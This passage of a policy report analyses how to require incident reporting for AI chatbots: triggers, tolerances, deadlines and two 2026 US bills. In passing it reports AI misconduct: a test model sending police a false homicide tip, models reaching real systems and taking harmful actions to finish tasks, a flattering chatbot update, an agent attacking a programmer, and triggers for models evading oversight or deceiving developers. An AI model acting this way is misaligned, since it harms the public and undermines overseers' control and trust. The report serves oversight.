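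Legislatures could end the argument by declaring chatbots to be products. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law that would do this, written by staff of the Consumer Federation of America, the privacy group EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Under the bill, a company would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if it had taken all reasonable care. This goes further than ordinary product liability, which normally requires a defect.

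The model bill would also require companies to assess their chatbots for risks and publish information every month. The attorney general or another authority would decide what they must publish. Users could download their own chat logs, which would help anyone trying to prove a claim. But the bill would not require companies to report individual incidents to a regulator. It would also prevent the government from demanding chat logs from a company without a wiretap warrant. This would protect users' privacy but make it very hard for a regulator to check a company's reports.

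A ruling that chatbots are products in liability cases would not put them under section 15(b), because the Consumer Product Safety Act has its own definition of a product. It covers an "article" that companies produce or distribute for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere, which includes a talking teddy bear but probably not an online chatbot. The Act is also mostly about physical injury and illness, so it would be a poor fit for privacy breaches or bad financial advice. A legislature can require chatbot companies to report hazards without deciding whether a chatbot is a product, as California did with SB 53.

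### The three American regimes compared

| | Cars (NHTSA) | Medical devices (FDA) | Consumer products (CPSC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The manufacturer knows, or should know, of a safety-related defect | The device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or had a malfunction likely to do so if it recurred | A possible substantial hazard, an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or a broken safety rule |
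| Deadline | 5 working days | 30 days; 5 working days in urgent cases | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation if the company is unsure |
| Who receives the report | NHTSA | FDA; hospitals also report to the manufacturer | CPSC |
| Notice to owners | Within 60 days of the defect report | None for a single report; customers receive notice of a recall | As part of a recall, usually on terms agreed with CPSC |
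| Publicity | Defect reports are public | Most reports are public, without personal details or trade secrets | Reports are confidential, with exceptions; recalls are public |
| Remedy | Free repair, replacement or refund | Correction or removal of the device | Repair, replacement or refund |
| Maximum civil penalty | $27,874 per violation; about $139 million per related series | $15,000 per violation; $1 million per proceeding, both before inflation adjustments | $120,000 per violation; $17.15 million per related series |

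## Deciding which failures must be reported

The laws above use different triggers, which are the conditions that make a report compulsory. A rule for chatbots can use one trigger or combine several. A chatbot company seldom sees what users do after a conversation, so a rule that requires proof of harm will leave out many failures that the company could have reported from its own logs.

### Four kinds of trigger

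The simplest trigger is confirmation that a company's chatbot has contributed to a death, an injury or some other listed harm. There are few such reports and each one matters, so a regulator can read them all. The company needs no new monitoring, because it can wait for a lawsuit or a news story. But the report comes too late to help the person harmed, and the company won't file one if nobody connects the harm to the chatbot.

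A rule could instead require a report of dangerous behaviour whether or not anyone was hurt, much as the FDA's malfunction rule does for medical devices. The company could apply this rule using only its logs, but it would have to file a very large number of reports and search more private conversations. A fixed list of dangerous behaviours will also be incomplete, since many risks depend on context and may appear only after launch, as Gailmard and colleagues point out.

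*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests a way to avoid fixed lists. Before launch, the developer would set out its claims about why the model does not threaten national security, and it would have to report any later event that weakened one of them. This could also work for ordinary chatbot failures. If OpenAI had claimed in advance that ChatGPT reliably refers suicidal users to a crisis line, it would have had to report its discovery that the safeguards weaken in long conversations, even if no one had died. Companies would have a reason to make their claims vague, so a regulator would have to approve the wording.

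A defect trigger applies when the company finds a fault in the product. One report can cover every conversation the fault affected, and it identifies a cause for the regulator to investigate. Much of the burden comes from arguing over what counts as a defect and when the company knew about it, as Hyundai and NHTSA did over engines. The trigger also misses dangerous answers with no identifiable fault behind them, since a chatbot that answers badly in one conversation in a hundred may be working as well as its developer can make it.

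The remaining option is a tolerance, a rate of harm set in advance, above which the company must report. It can catch a decline spread over millions of conversations, even if no single one looks alarming and nobody knows the cause. It won't catch a rare catastrophe, because one conversation that helps someone build a weapon barely changes the rate. It also requires the company to keep sampling and grading conversations. Counting failures would take less work, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that raw counts of AI incidents, like counts of the FDA's device reports, rise with use as well as with harm.

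The four triggers would have treated the earlier cases quite differently:

| Case | Confirmed harm | Dangerous behaviour | Defect | Rate above tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ibuprofen answer that the woman ignores | No | Yes, if the company finds the conversation | Only if the company finds a repeatable fault | Only if such answers have become common |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Unlikely, because nobody proved an injury | Yes, if the rule lists encouraging impulsive acts | Yes, at the latest when OpenAI withdrew it | Only if OpenAI had measured flattery, which it hadn't |
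| Adam Raine's death | Yes, if a possible contribution is enough | Possibly, before he died | Yes, once OpenAI knew that its safeguards weakened | Only if unsafe replies had become more common overall |
| Grok's sexualised images | Yes | Yes | Open to dispute, since X blamed users | Yes, probably within days |

### A stress test on ten incidents

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, by Francesca Gomez and five colleagues, tests a set of triggers on real cases. The triggers are meant to identify incidents that need an international response. That is a higher bar than for a report to a national regulator, but many of the design problems are the same.

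Gomez and her colleagues started with 27 possible considerations and ended with eight criteria. They left out intent, for example, because assessors can rarely establish it early on. An assessor works through the eight in order:

1. Did an AI system contribute to the incident?
2. Does the rule exclude this kind of incident, such as military use?
3. Does the incident need immediate escalation because it involves expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model?
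4. Does it belong to a pattern of incidents that should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm did it cause, and did the harm reach Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Is it spreading across borders in a way that needs international action?
7. Did it cause irreversible harm with consequences in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems may share?

The possible outcomes are escalation, an alert to other countries, or no international action. Gomez and her colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, and also varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change:

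| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok produces sexualised images of real people | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with generative AI | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network plants false stories for AI models to train on | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
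| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police stop an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI is unconfirmed | No action |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to choose targets | No action (military) |
| OpenAI does not alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting | No action |

The criteria worked best on incidents with a clear beginning and a traceable cause, such as the espionage. They worked less well on harm that builds up over time. Psychological harm scored only Level 3 in several categories, and the method could not add the categories together. The scale also did not account for children among the victims of Grok's images. Gomez and colleagues call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for psychological harm and large-scale manipulation.

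But their account of the Grok case is inconsistent. In one passage, the images meet the severity criterion once the assessors consider them together. In another, neither the images nor the psychological harm reaches Level 4, and both escalate only because they cross borders. The outcome is the same, but a country writing a purely national rule would need to know which explanation is right, because it couldn't rely on a cross-border test.

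Gomez and colleagues use the Tumbler Ridge case to show why some reports should come before confirmed harm. Yet their own criteria exclude the case, because the AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. A duty to warn the police about a user may not belong in a rule about AI-caused harm.

The test provides little evidence of how accurate the criteria are. Gomez and her colleagues tested their own framework by walkthrough, applying the rules to the documented facts of each case and discussing the result. No independent panel had decided beforehand which of the ten incidents should be escalated, so they had no correct answers to compare their results with. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently and recommend exercises with outside participants.

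The more useful result concerns existing rules. Gomez and her colleagues compared their criteria with the EU AI Act, its Code of Practice and California's SB 53, and a later workshop version of the study identifies four design patterns that cause rules to miss incidents:

- The rule waits for confirmed harm, although the developer who sees the dangerous event often can't see its consequences.
- The rule assesses each incident alone, so thousands of small harms never add up to a reportable one.
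- The rule relies on legal terms that nobody can test quickly, such as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights.
- The rule looks for separate events, although some harm goes on continuously.

Readers can check most of these findings against the wording of the laws, so the findings don't depend much on the ten walkthroughs. But that wording is hard to apply in practice. An engineer can count replies that contain instructions for self-harm, but can't measure "serious harm to a person's health" when the person has closed the app. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident occurs.

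The proposed rule would require an immediate report, before harm is confirmed, when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no one organisation can see both the danger and the harm. A single unsafe reply about suicide meets two of these conditions but usually not the one about likelihood, because most people who receive such a reply will not die as a result. Across 20,000 such replies, however, a death becomes much more likely, so the rule has to apply to the replies as a group.

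### Harm with no beginning or end

OpenAI's weekly estimates suggest that some chatbot users are in distress at any given time. Gomez and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study in which researchers looked through 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and mild forms in one in 50 to one in 70.

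An event-based rule works poorly for figures like these. If the existence of the harm triggers a report, every large chatbot company will report constantly, and regulators will stop paying attention. If it doesn't, the harm can double without anyone having to report it. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the useful trigger is a spike or a sustained rise above an agreed baseline.

To set such a trigger, companies and regulators would first need to agree on common categories of harm, then replace occasional research papers with continuous monitoring, and then set tolerances. That order is sensible but slow. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, accept that somebody still has to define the acceptable baselines and the change that should trigger escalation. Until somebody does, each company in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal.

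A tolerance should also measure something the company controls, such as unsafe replies to distressed users, rather than distress itself. Distress among users may rise because of a recession, or because people in crisis have heard that a chatbot is helpful. A company could meet a tolerance for distress by turning these people away.

### Aggregation and tolerances in financial rules

Gomez and colleagues borrow from finance, where regulators have long had to decide when many small losses amount to a reportable one. One of their models is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which makes banks, insurers and other financial companies report serious IT failures. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines a major incident as one that affects a critical service and either involves malicious access that may lead to data losses or meets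 at least two of six thresholds, which include:

- more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for an important service
- an impact in at least two EU countries
- costs above €100,000

The regulation also counts minor incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Companies have to check for such patterns every month. A chatbot rule could adopt this almost unchanged. If a company corrected the same kind of dangerous drug advice in March and again in June, it would have to consider both failures together, even if neither was large enough to report on its own.

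The thresholds themselves would work badly for chatbots. Almost any fault in a popular chatbot lasts more than a day and reaches two countries, so even a trivial one would meet two of the thresholds. They also measure the size of an incident, whereas a tolerance is a limit on a rate. Gomez and colleagues compare tolerances to the way financial regulators monitor fraud losses against a baseline, but the DORA regulation contains no such limit.

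The EU's payment rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, normally require a payment company to put customers through an extra identity check, but let it skip the check for low-risk online payments while its fraud rate stays at or below a reference rate. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the reference rate for card payments at 0.13% for amounts up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500.

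A company that uses this exemption must immediately report a fraud rate above the limit and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it loses the exemption for that type of payment and amount. It can recover the exemption after one quarter at or below the limit. These rules don't require proof that a particular fraud was the company's fault.

The rules also specify the calculation. A company divides the value of fraudulent remote payments by the value of all remote payments of the same type over 90 days. It must include payments with and without the extra check, and frauds where it recovered the money, so it can't improve the figure by choosing which payments to count. Auditors review the result. Companies still needed more guidance, and the EBA, the EU's banking authority, clarified that they should do the calculation once every calendar quarter.

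Unsafe replies are harder to count than fraud. A customer who notices money missing will usually complain to the bank, but a suicidal user is unlikely to complain that a chatbot failed to mention a crisis line, so the chatbot company has to look for such failures itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has 2,000,000 conversations about self-harm a week and gives an unsafe reply in 1% of them. The regulator allows a rate of up to 1.25%. An update then raises the rate to 1.6%. The company can't read every conversation, so each week it grades a random sample of 5,000. These figures are invented.

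| | Rate | Conversations with an unsafe reply each week | Expected number in the audit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1% | 20,000 | 50 | 7.0 |
| Tolerance | 1.25% | 25,000 | 62.5 | 7.9 |
| After the update | 1.6% | 32,000 | 80 | 8.9 |

The standard error measures how much the audit result typically varies by chance. For a sample of n conversations and a rate p, it is √(n × p × (1 − p)). At the rate before the update, it is √(5,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 7.0, so a result of 80 is (80 − 50) / 7.0, or about 4.3 standard errors, above the baseline. At the tolerance, the standard error is about 7.9, so the same result is (80 − 62.5) / 7.9, or about 2.2 standard errors, above the tolerance. The first gap would almost never occur by chance, so the company could be confident that the chatbot had got worse. The evidence that the rate exceeded the tolerance would be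 weaker but still fairly good.

The rule must also specify which audit result requires a report. If the limit is 63, just above the tolerance, an audit will catch the update about 98% of the time, but it will also raise a false alarm in about 4% of weeks when the chatbot is at its normal 1%, or roughly twice a year. Raising the limit to 76, which requires stronger evidence, nearly eliminates false alarms but reduces each audit's chance of catching the update to about 69%. With a sample of 20,000 and the same standard of evidence, that chance rises to more than 99%. A low limit followed by a quick second sample is probably best for self-harm, because an unnecessary audit does little harm compared with another week of unsafe replies.

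Repeated audits also make false alarms more likely. If the true rate is exactly at the tolerance and each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Sequential tests account for repeated checks as data arrive. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, note that such tests already help monitor vaccines and medical devices.

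A trigger that requires a death would do much worse. Suppose that one unsafe reply in 100,000 contributes to a death and that the company hears about one in ten of these deaths. In the four weeks after the update, 128,000 conversations would contain an unsafe reply. If each contained only one, they would contribute to an average of 1.28 deaths, and the company would hear of an average of 0.128. It would have about an 88% chance of hearing of none. If the company replaced the model after a month, the trigger would probably never fire.

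Even if a death were discovered, it would not show that the update had made things worse, because the old version would have contributed to 0.8 deaths on average over the same period.

DORA's client threshold would also work poorly here. In one week the unsafe replies reach at most 32,000 people, well below both 100,000 and 10% of users. If every conversation involves a different person, the cumulative total passes 100,000 in the fourth week after the update, but the old version would also have passed it in the sixth week. Any persistent problem will eventually exceed a limit on the total, whether or not it is getting worse.

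A tolerance can miss a gradual rise in the failure rate. If the rule required a report only when the rate rose by more than 25% from the previous quarter, a company could let it rise by 10% every quarter without ever reporting. A rate that started at 1% would reach 1.46% after a year. A fixed limit of 1.25% would catch this in the third quarter. The regulator should therefore set a fixed limit and lower it as chatbots improve.

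The chatbot in the example already gives 20,000 unsafe replies a week, and without a regulatory limit the company would decide in private how many more to accept. A regulator therefore has reason to set a limit, though accepting 25,000 a week may seem callous. The company could still have to report a death that its chatbot may have contributed to, even when the weekly total is within the limit.

### Objections

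Companies may stop measuring harm if they have to report what they find. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) show why with an economic model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. When disclosure is voluntary, a company has more reason to investigate its product because it can publish good news and withhold bad news. When disclosure is mandatory, the public learns more of what companies know, but companies investigate less, and society could end up worse off. In an earlier version, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) found the same when companies are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where companies pay for harm even if they took care, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Courts have not settled which standard applies to chatbots, so a regulator can't rely on strict liability to solve the problem.

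In the model, companies choose whether to investigate, but a rule could require the weekly audit. Payment companies must record and monitor their fraud rates to use the exemption, so a company that stops measuring loses that benefit. A chatbot regulator could likewise let a company skip an expensive safeguard, such as human review of every conversation its filters flag, only while audits show that unsafe replies stay within the tolerance.

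A company could still measure badly. If the graders in the example missed 30% of unsafe replies, they would find an average of 56 after the update, fewer than the 62.5 expected if the failure rate were exactly at the tolerance. Honest graders can also disagree, as the clinicians who rated OpenAI's answers did. The regulator should therefore periodically test graders on a fixed set of conversations with agreed answers, to check that their standards haven't slipped.

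Causation is also hard to prove, especially for suicide, which usually has several causes. Gomez and colleagues found that when harm accumulates over thousands of interactions, the question of whether any one of them would have ended differently without the AI is "essentially unanswerable." This is a serious objection to requiring proof of causation before a failure must be reported. It matters much less if the reporting trigger counts unsafe replies, because a grader can judge a reply without knowing what happened to the user.

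The objection still has some force, because a tolerance for unsafe replies assumes that they do some harm. If they turned out to do very little, the company would be spending money on audits for nothing. User reports could help test this assumption. Dai and colleagues look for groups that are overrepresented among people who report harm. If teenagers were 10% of a chatbot's users but 17.5% of those reporting harm, they would be overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. This could be because they report harm more readily, but if they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per actual harm as the average user, their true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. That would give the regulator good reason to investigate how the chatbot treats teenagers, though it would not prove what caused any one teenager's injury.

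Companies also define harm differently. OpenAI's distress estimates count users, while the Anthropic study counted conversations, so their percentages are barely comparable. A company can also lower its rate by changing what it counts. If the company in the example widened its definition of a self-harm conversation until there were 4,000,000 a week, and all the added conversations were harmless, the same 32,000 failures would be 0.8%, well within the tolerance.

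The payment rules show that a regulator can impose a common formula, but agreeing on what counts as an unsafe reply will take longer than agreeing on what counts as a fraudulent payment. Until then, each company could keep its own definition if it disclosed that definition to the regulator and applied it to both old and new versions of a chatbot. That would be enough to detect a decline in one product, but not to compare the safety of different companies' chatbots.

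Finally, too many reports could overwhelm the regulator. Sidhu and colleagues describe a debate over whether to require reports only of serious incidents or of every incident and near miss, and they warn that a wider scope could burden both companies and authorities. According to RegAlert's *Final Report on Draft RTS on Classification of Major Incidents* (2024), EU financial regulators made an effect on critical services a condition for classifying any incident as major and adjusted the client thresholds to reduce the number of reports.

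The danger depends heavily on what triggers a report. If every unsafe reply were reportable, the company in the example would file 20,000 reports in a normal week. With a tolerance, it would usually file none, and it would file one after the update. But if ten companies each audited 20 categories of harm every week, they would produce more than 400 false alarms a year with the low limit from the example and only a handful with the higher limit. Requiring a second sample before a full report would remove most of the remaining false alarms.

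Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking for more documentation when an incident is more severe, and point out that reporting burdens companies only when an incident occurs. That is true of reports about individual deaths and defects, but a tolerance requires regular audits even when nothing goes wrong. It would be reasonable to limit those audits to the chatbots with the most users and to a few serious kinds of harm, such as unsafe replies about suicide and dangerous medical advice.

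## Deciding who reports, to whom and how fast

Once a failure meets the trigger, a rule has to specify which company reports it, to which office and by when. The two main bills in Congress would require the developers of powerful models to report, which would leave out many companies that run chatbots. The bills' deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident, however long that takes.

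### What the operator and the developer can each see

If one company (the developer) trains a model and another (the operator) runs the chatbot, users will usually complain to the operator. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had experienced a problem with a product, in which 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. The operator also knows what instructions it gave the chatbot and can often contact the user. The developer knows when the model changed and can retrain it. It may also be the only company that can tell whether the same failure is appearing in other companies' products.

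Suppose three pharmacy chains run chatbots on the same model, and each receives one complaint that its chatbot approved ibuprofen for someone on a blood thinner. Each chain could reasonably treat its complaint as a one-off. If the model's developer heard about all three, it would suspect the model and could warn everyone else who uses it.

An operator should report any death or serious injury that its chatbot may have contributed to, and pass dangerous answers to the developer within a day or two. The developer should report faults in the model and warn every operator that uses the affected version. A company that is both operator and developer would have both duties. Under CPSC's actual-knowledge test, neither company could skip a report by assuming that the other had filed one.

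This will produce some duplicates, but they can be useful. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had already submitted.

The division works less well when an operator downloads a model and runs its own copy. The developer can't withdraw the copy and never sees its conversations, so the operator has to investigate alone. The developer can still warn the operator about faults found elsewhere.

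### Small companies with vulnerable users

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the two bills, uses the same computing threshold as the state frontier laws. Computing power is a reasonable guide to whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but a poor one to how many people confide in a chatbot. A company with 20 employees could run a companion chatbot for a million teenagers on a much smaller model, or on another company's, and none of these laws would apply to it. California's companion chatbot laws would apply, but they don't require operators to report individual incidents to the state.

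There is a decent case for sparing small companies some of the reporting work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for developers and deployers and might not yield much useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

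The burden on a small company depends on the task, though. In the earlier worked example, a company graded 5,000 of its 2,000,000 weekly conversations about self-harm, or 0.25%. A company with 20,000 such conversations a week would need a sample of nearly the same size to measure its failure rate as precisely, so it would have to grade almost a quarter of them. Regular audits are therefore much harder on small companies, but reporting a death takes a small company little more work than it takes a large one, and the small company will have fewer deaths to report.

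American car law roughly ties reporting duties to company size. Every manufacturer must report defects, but only the larger ones must send NHTSA early-warning data. A chatbot rule could likewise require every operator to report deaths, serious injuries and known faults, but require audits only of operators with more than a certain number of users. That number should be lower for chatbots marketed as companions or available to children.

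The FRONTIER Act similarly distinguishes among frontier developers. All of them would have to report incidents. Yearly audits would apply only to developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The strictest supervision, by government-licensed verifiers, would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A small companion chatbot company is outside all three tiers because it isn't a frontier developer.

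### When it happened, when the company noticed and when it reported

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, writing "I may have information regarding this case" on the tip form (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Anthropic was testing the model, so the incident did not involve a deployed chatbot, but its dates are unusually clear. Anthropic detected the tip in late September (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026) and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

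Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic noticed. Under a 15-day limit from discovery, like California's for critical safety incidents, its report would probably have been on time. A 72-hour limit would have shortened the delay by 12 days at most, and the police would still have had a false tip in a homicide case for about two months.

Anthropic's other test incidents that year followed the same pattern. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real computer systems of three organisations during security tests. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had not noticed them either until OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face prompted it to review 141,006 test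 runs, as Fortune (2026) reported. It published the results little more than a week after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic therefore disclosed the incidents quickly once it had found them, but the earliest were about three months old by then.

A chatbot failure can go unnoticed in the same way, with more people exposed to it. In the worked example, an update caused 12,000 extra unsafe replies about self-harm every week. If nobody noticed for ten weeks, the total would reach 120,000, and the company would not have missed any deadline.

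One remedy would be to count the deadline from the incident itself. But that would punish companies for failures that nobody could have noticed in time, and would give a company that found an old failure a reason to bury it. NHTSA's approach of counting from when the company should have known is fairer, though the agency has to prove this afterwards, often against the company's lawyers. A rule can avoid much of that argument by saying in advance what a company must do to find failures:

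- read complaints about serious harm within a set number of days
- regularly grade a random sample of conversations on the most dangerous subjects
- search its past logs when another company discloses a failure that its own model could share
- keep logs long enough to allow such a search, in a form that staff can't quietly alter

The third duty is easy to write into a rule, and it is the one that worked in July 2026. Anthropic had an easier job than a chatbot company would, because it was searching records of its own tests and not its customers' private messages. It later extended the search to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No human team could have read that many. A chatbot company could also use software for most of the search and have people read only the conversations it flags.

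Every report should also give all three dates: when the incident happened, when the company detected it and when the report was submitted. A regulator could then tell whether a company failed to look for incidents or found one and kept quiet. These problems call for different remedies. Neither bill in Congress would guarantee that reports include all three dates. The other main bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) (H.R. 9477), requires the date of discovery but not the date of the incident. The FRONTIER Act does the reverse. A report on the Philadelphia tip under H.R. 9477 could show a delay of a week or two. Under the FRONTIER Act it would show more than two months, but the government couldn't tell whether Anthropic had known all along. Either bill would let officials ask for the missing date by regulation.

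### Reporting in stages

It is hard for a company to explain an incident fully by a short deadline, because finding out why a model misbehaved can take weeks. Wei and Heim suggest requiring companies to report severe incidents soon after discovery and add details as they investigate. Officials can use the first report to decide whether they need to act.

Anthropic first disclosed its test incidents on 30 July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, said that the models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, and that a deeper analysis was under way. It also covered an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported on 4 August. A later analysis by Anthropic found that the models themselves tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet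 and were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic also brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate for an initial eight weeks. If a rule had required only one early report, that report might have given the misconfiguration as the whole cause.

For a chatbot, the stages could look like this. The intervals for updates and the final report come from the EU's Code of Practice.

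| Stage | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that the failure is reportable | Model version and chatbot affected; what it did; the three dates, as far as known; whether it is still happening; any temporary fix; a rough range for users exposed |
| Update | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the failure | Date of the change that started it; estimated number of users exposed, with the method; known deaths and injuries; sample conversations; suspected cause; other operators affected |
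| Final report | Within 60 days of resolving the failure | Cause and the evidence for it; the fix; failure rate before and after; why tests and monitoring missed it; corrections to earlier figures |

OpenAI's short first post about the update that made GPT-4o flatter users could have served as a first notice with only a few more facts. Its longer second post was close to a final report.

Sample conversations are the most useful item in the table and the most intrusive. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with incidents involving AI agents, recommends that standard reports avoid free text. Companies would choose from categories broad enough that each contains many reports, and the level of detail would depend on whether the report was for the public, for people trying to reproduce the failure or for a court. That would protect users, but a broad category such as "unsafe mental health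 reply" could cover both a missing crisis number and instructions for self-harm. A regulator needs to read some actual replies to judge how serious they are. Companies could use categories in the main report and separately send a random sample of conversations with names removed. The sample has to be random because a company that picks its own examples will be tempted to pick mild ones.

First notices will contain mistakes, and a company that expects a fine for each one will wait to report until it is certain. A rule should let companies correct honest errors without penalty but punish them for leaving out something they knew, as Cruise did when it omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

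In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices that also call for more than one message. According to Hoefer, the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the AI agent did, find the root cause, write an after-action report, and strengthen controls before the system goes back into operation. The practices apply to training and testing, so they would suit the Philadelphia tip better than a dangerous answer in ChatGPT.

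### The two bills compared

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices, which form the first seven rows of this table. The last two rows add timing, which isn't one of the seven.

| | H.R. 9477 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mainly early warning | Oversight and enforcement |
| Who reports to whom | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates, to that department | Frontier developers, and the public if they wish, to the Commerce Department; state attorneys general can ask for copies |
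| Type of incident | Threats to national security or public safety | Catastrophic harm, theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control, deception of the developer |
| How far the risk has developed | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour, some near misses | Harm, and some events without harm |
| Enforcement | Up to $2 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
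| Anonymity | Confidential | Confidential |
| After the report | Commerce informs congressional leaders | Commerce reviews it and publishes nothing on single cases; yearly anonymised summary for Congress and the president |
| Deadline | 7 days after the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that something reportable has happened | 72 hours after it has facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours to the police if lives are at imminent risk |
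| Date the report must give | Discovery | Incident |

The daily penalties are far higher than those in the state frontier laws. A company that knowingly reported 60 days late could owe up to $120 million under H.R. 9477 and up to $60 million under the FRONTIER Act, which could persuade a company to report on time if it thinks the incident is likely to come out. But penalties build up only after the reporting deadline, so a company that never finds a failure owes nothing. H.R. 9477 doesn't require companies to monitor for failures. The FRONTIER Act is better because it requires larger developers to publish how they identify incidents and to have auditors check that they follow that procedure, but the developers write the procedure themselves.

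H.R. 9477 has the wider trigger. It covers a model's attempts to evade oversight or safeguards, credible attempts to steal its weights, and capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks, building weapons or automating AI research. A near miss counts if only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm, but not if the developer's own safeguards did. The AI Incident Database has a similar rule for near harm.

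The bill's list does not include a wrong drug dose, encouragement of a user's delusions or an unsafe reply about suicide. The Commerce Department could issue regulations adding events that involve "serious harm" to public safety, which could cover some ordinary chatbot failures. Only companies that train or substantially modify a designated model would have to report, so a pharmacy that only writes instructions for another company's model would not.

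The FRONTIER Act keeps California's definition of a catastrophic risk almost intact, but counts theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. It would therefore cover more near misses than SB 53 but no more everyday harm, so it would treat the flattering update and Adam Raine's death the same way SB 53 does.

For chatbots, the FRONTIER Act's effect on state law may matter more than its reporting duty. The Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Its examples include a "material failure of a safety mitigation", which describes an unsafe reply to a suicidal user fairly well. This part of the bill covers developers and models of any size. A state could therefore lose the power to require such a report from OpenAI even though no federal law required one.

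The bill makes exceptions that would let states protect children from AI systems, enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, and regulate companies that deploy AI, provided they don't regulate how developers build, test or release models. So California's laws for young users of companion chatbots would probably survive, while the reporting duties in the three state frontier laws probably would not. It is less clear whether a rule covering adults who use ChatGPT would survive, because OpenAI both develops and deploys it, and the bill's exemption for deployers excludes companies that do both. A state drafting such a rule now would be wise to put the duty on whoever operates the chatbot and tie it to the conversations rather than the model.

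The bill's sponsors want one national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is a reasonable aim for reports on stolen weights, which hardly differ from state to state, but a weaker argument for blocking state rules on harms the national standard leaves out. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the bill sets no end date.

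Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Representative Nathaniel Moran's H.R. 9477 dates from June. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, taking it from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two weeks later, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled in Congress. Any bill that this Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills.

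Some researchers also focus on extreme risks. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* would require reporting of threats to national security, and groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and certain dangerous biological research. GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, recommended in 2026 that reporting regimes cover near misses and encourage candid, early reports, according to Hoefer. H.R. 9477 partly does both by covering some near misses and limiting how the government and courts can use reports against the company that files them.

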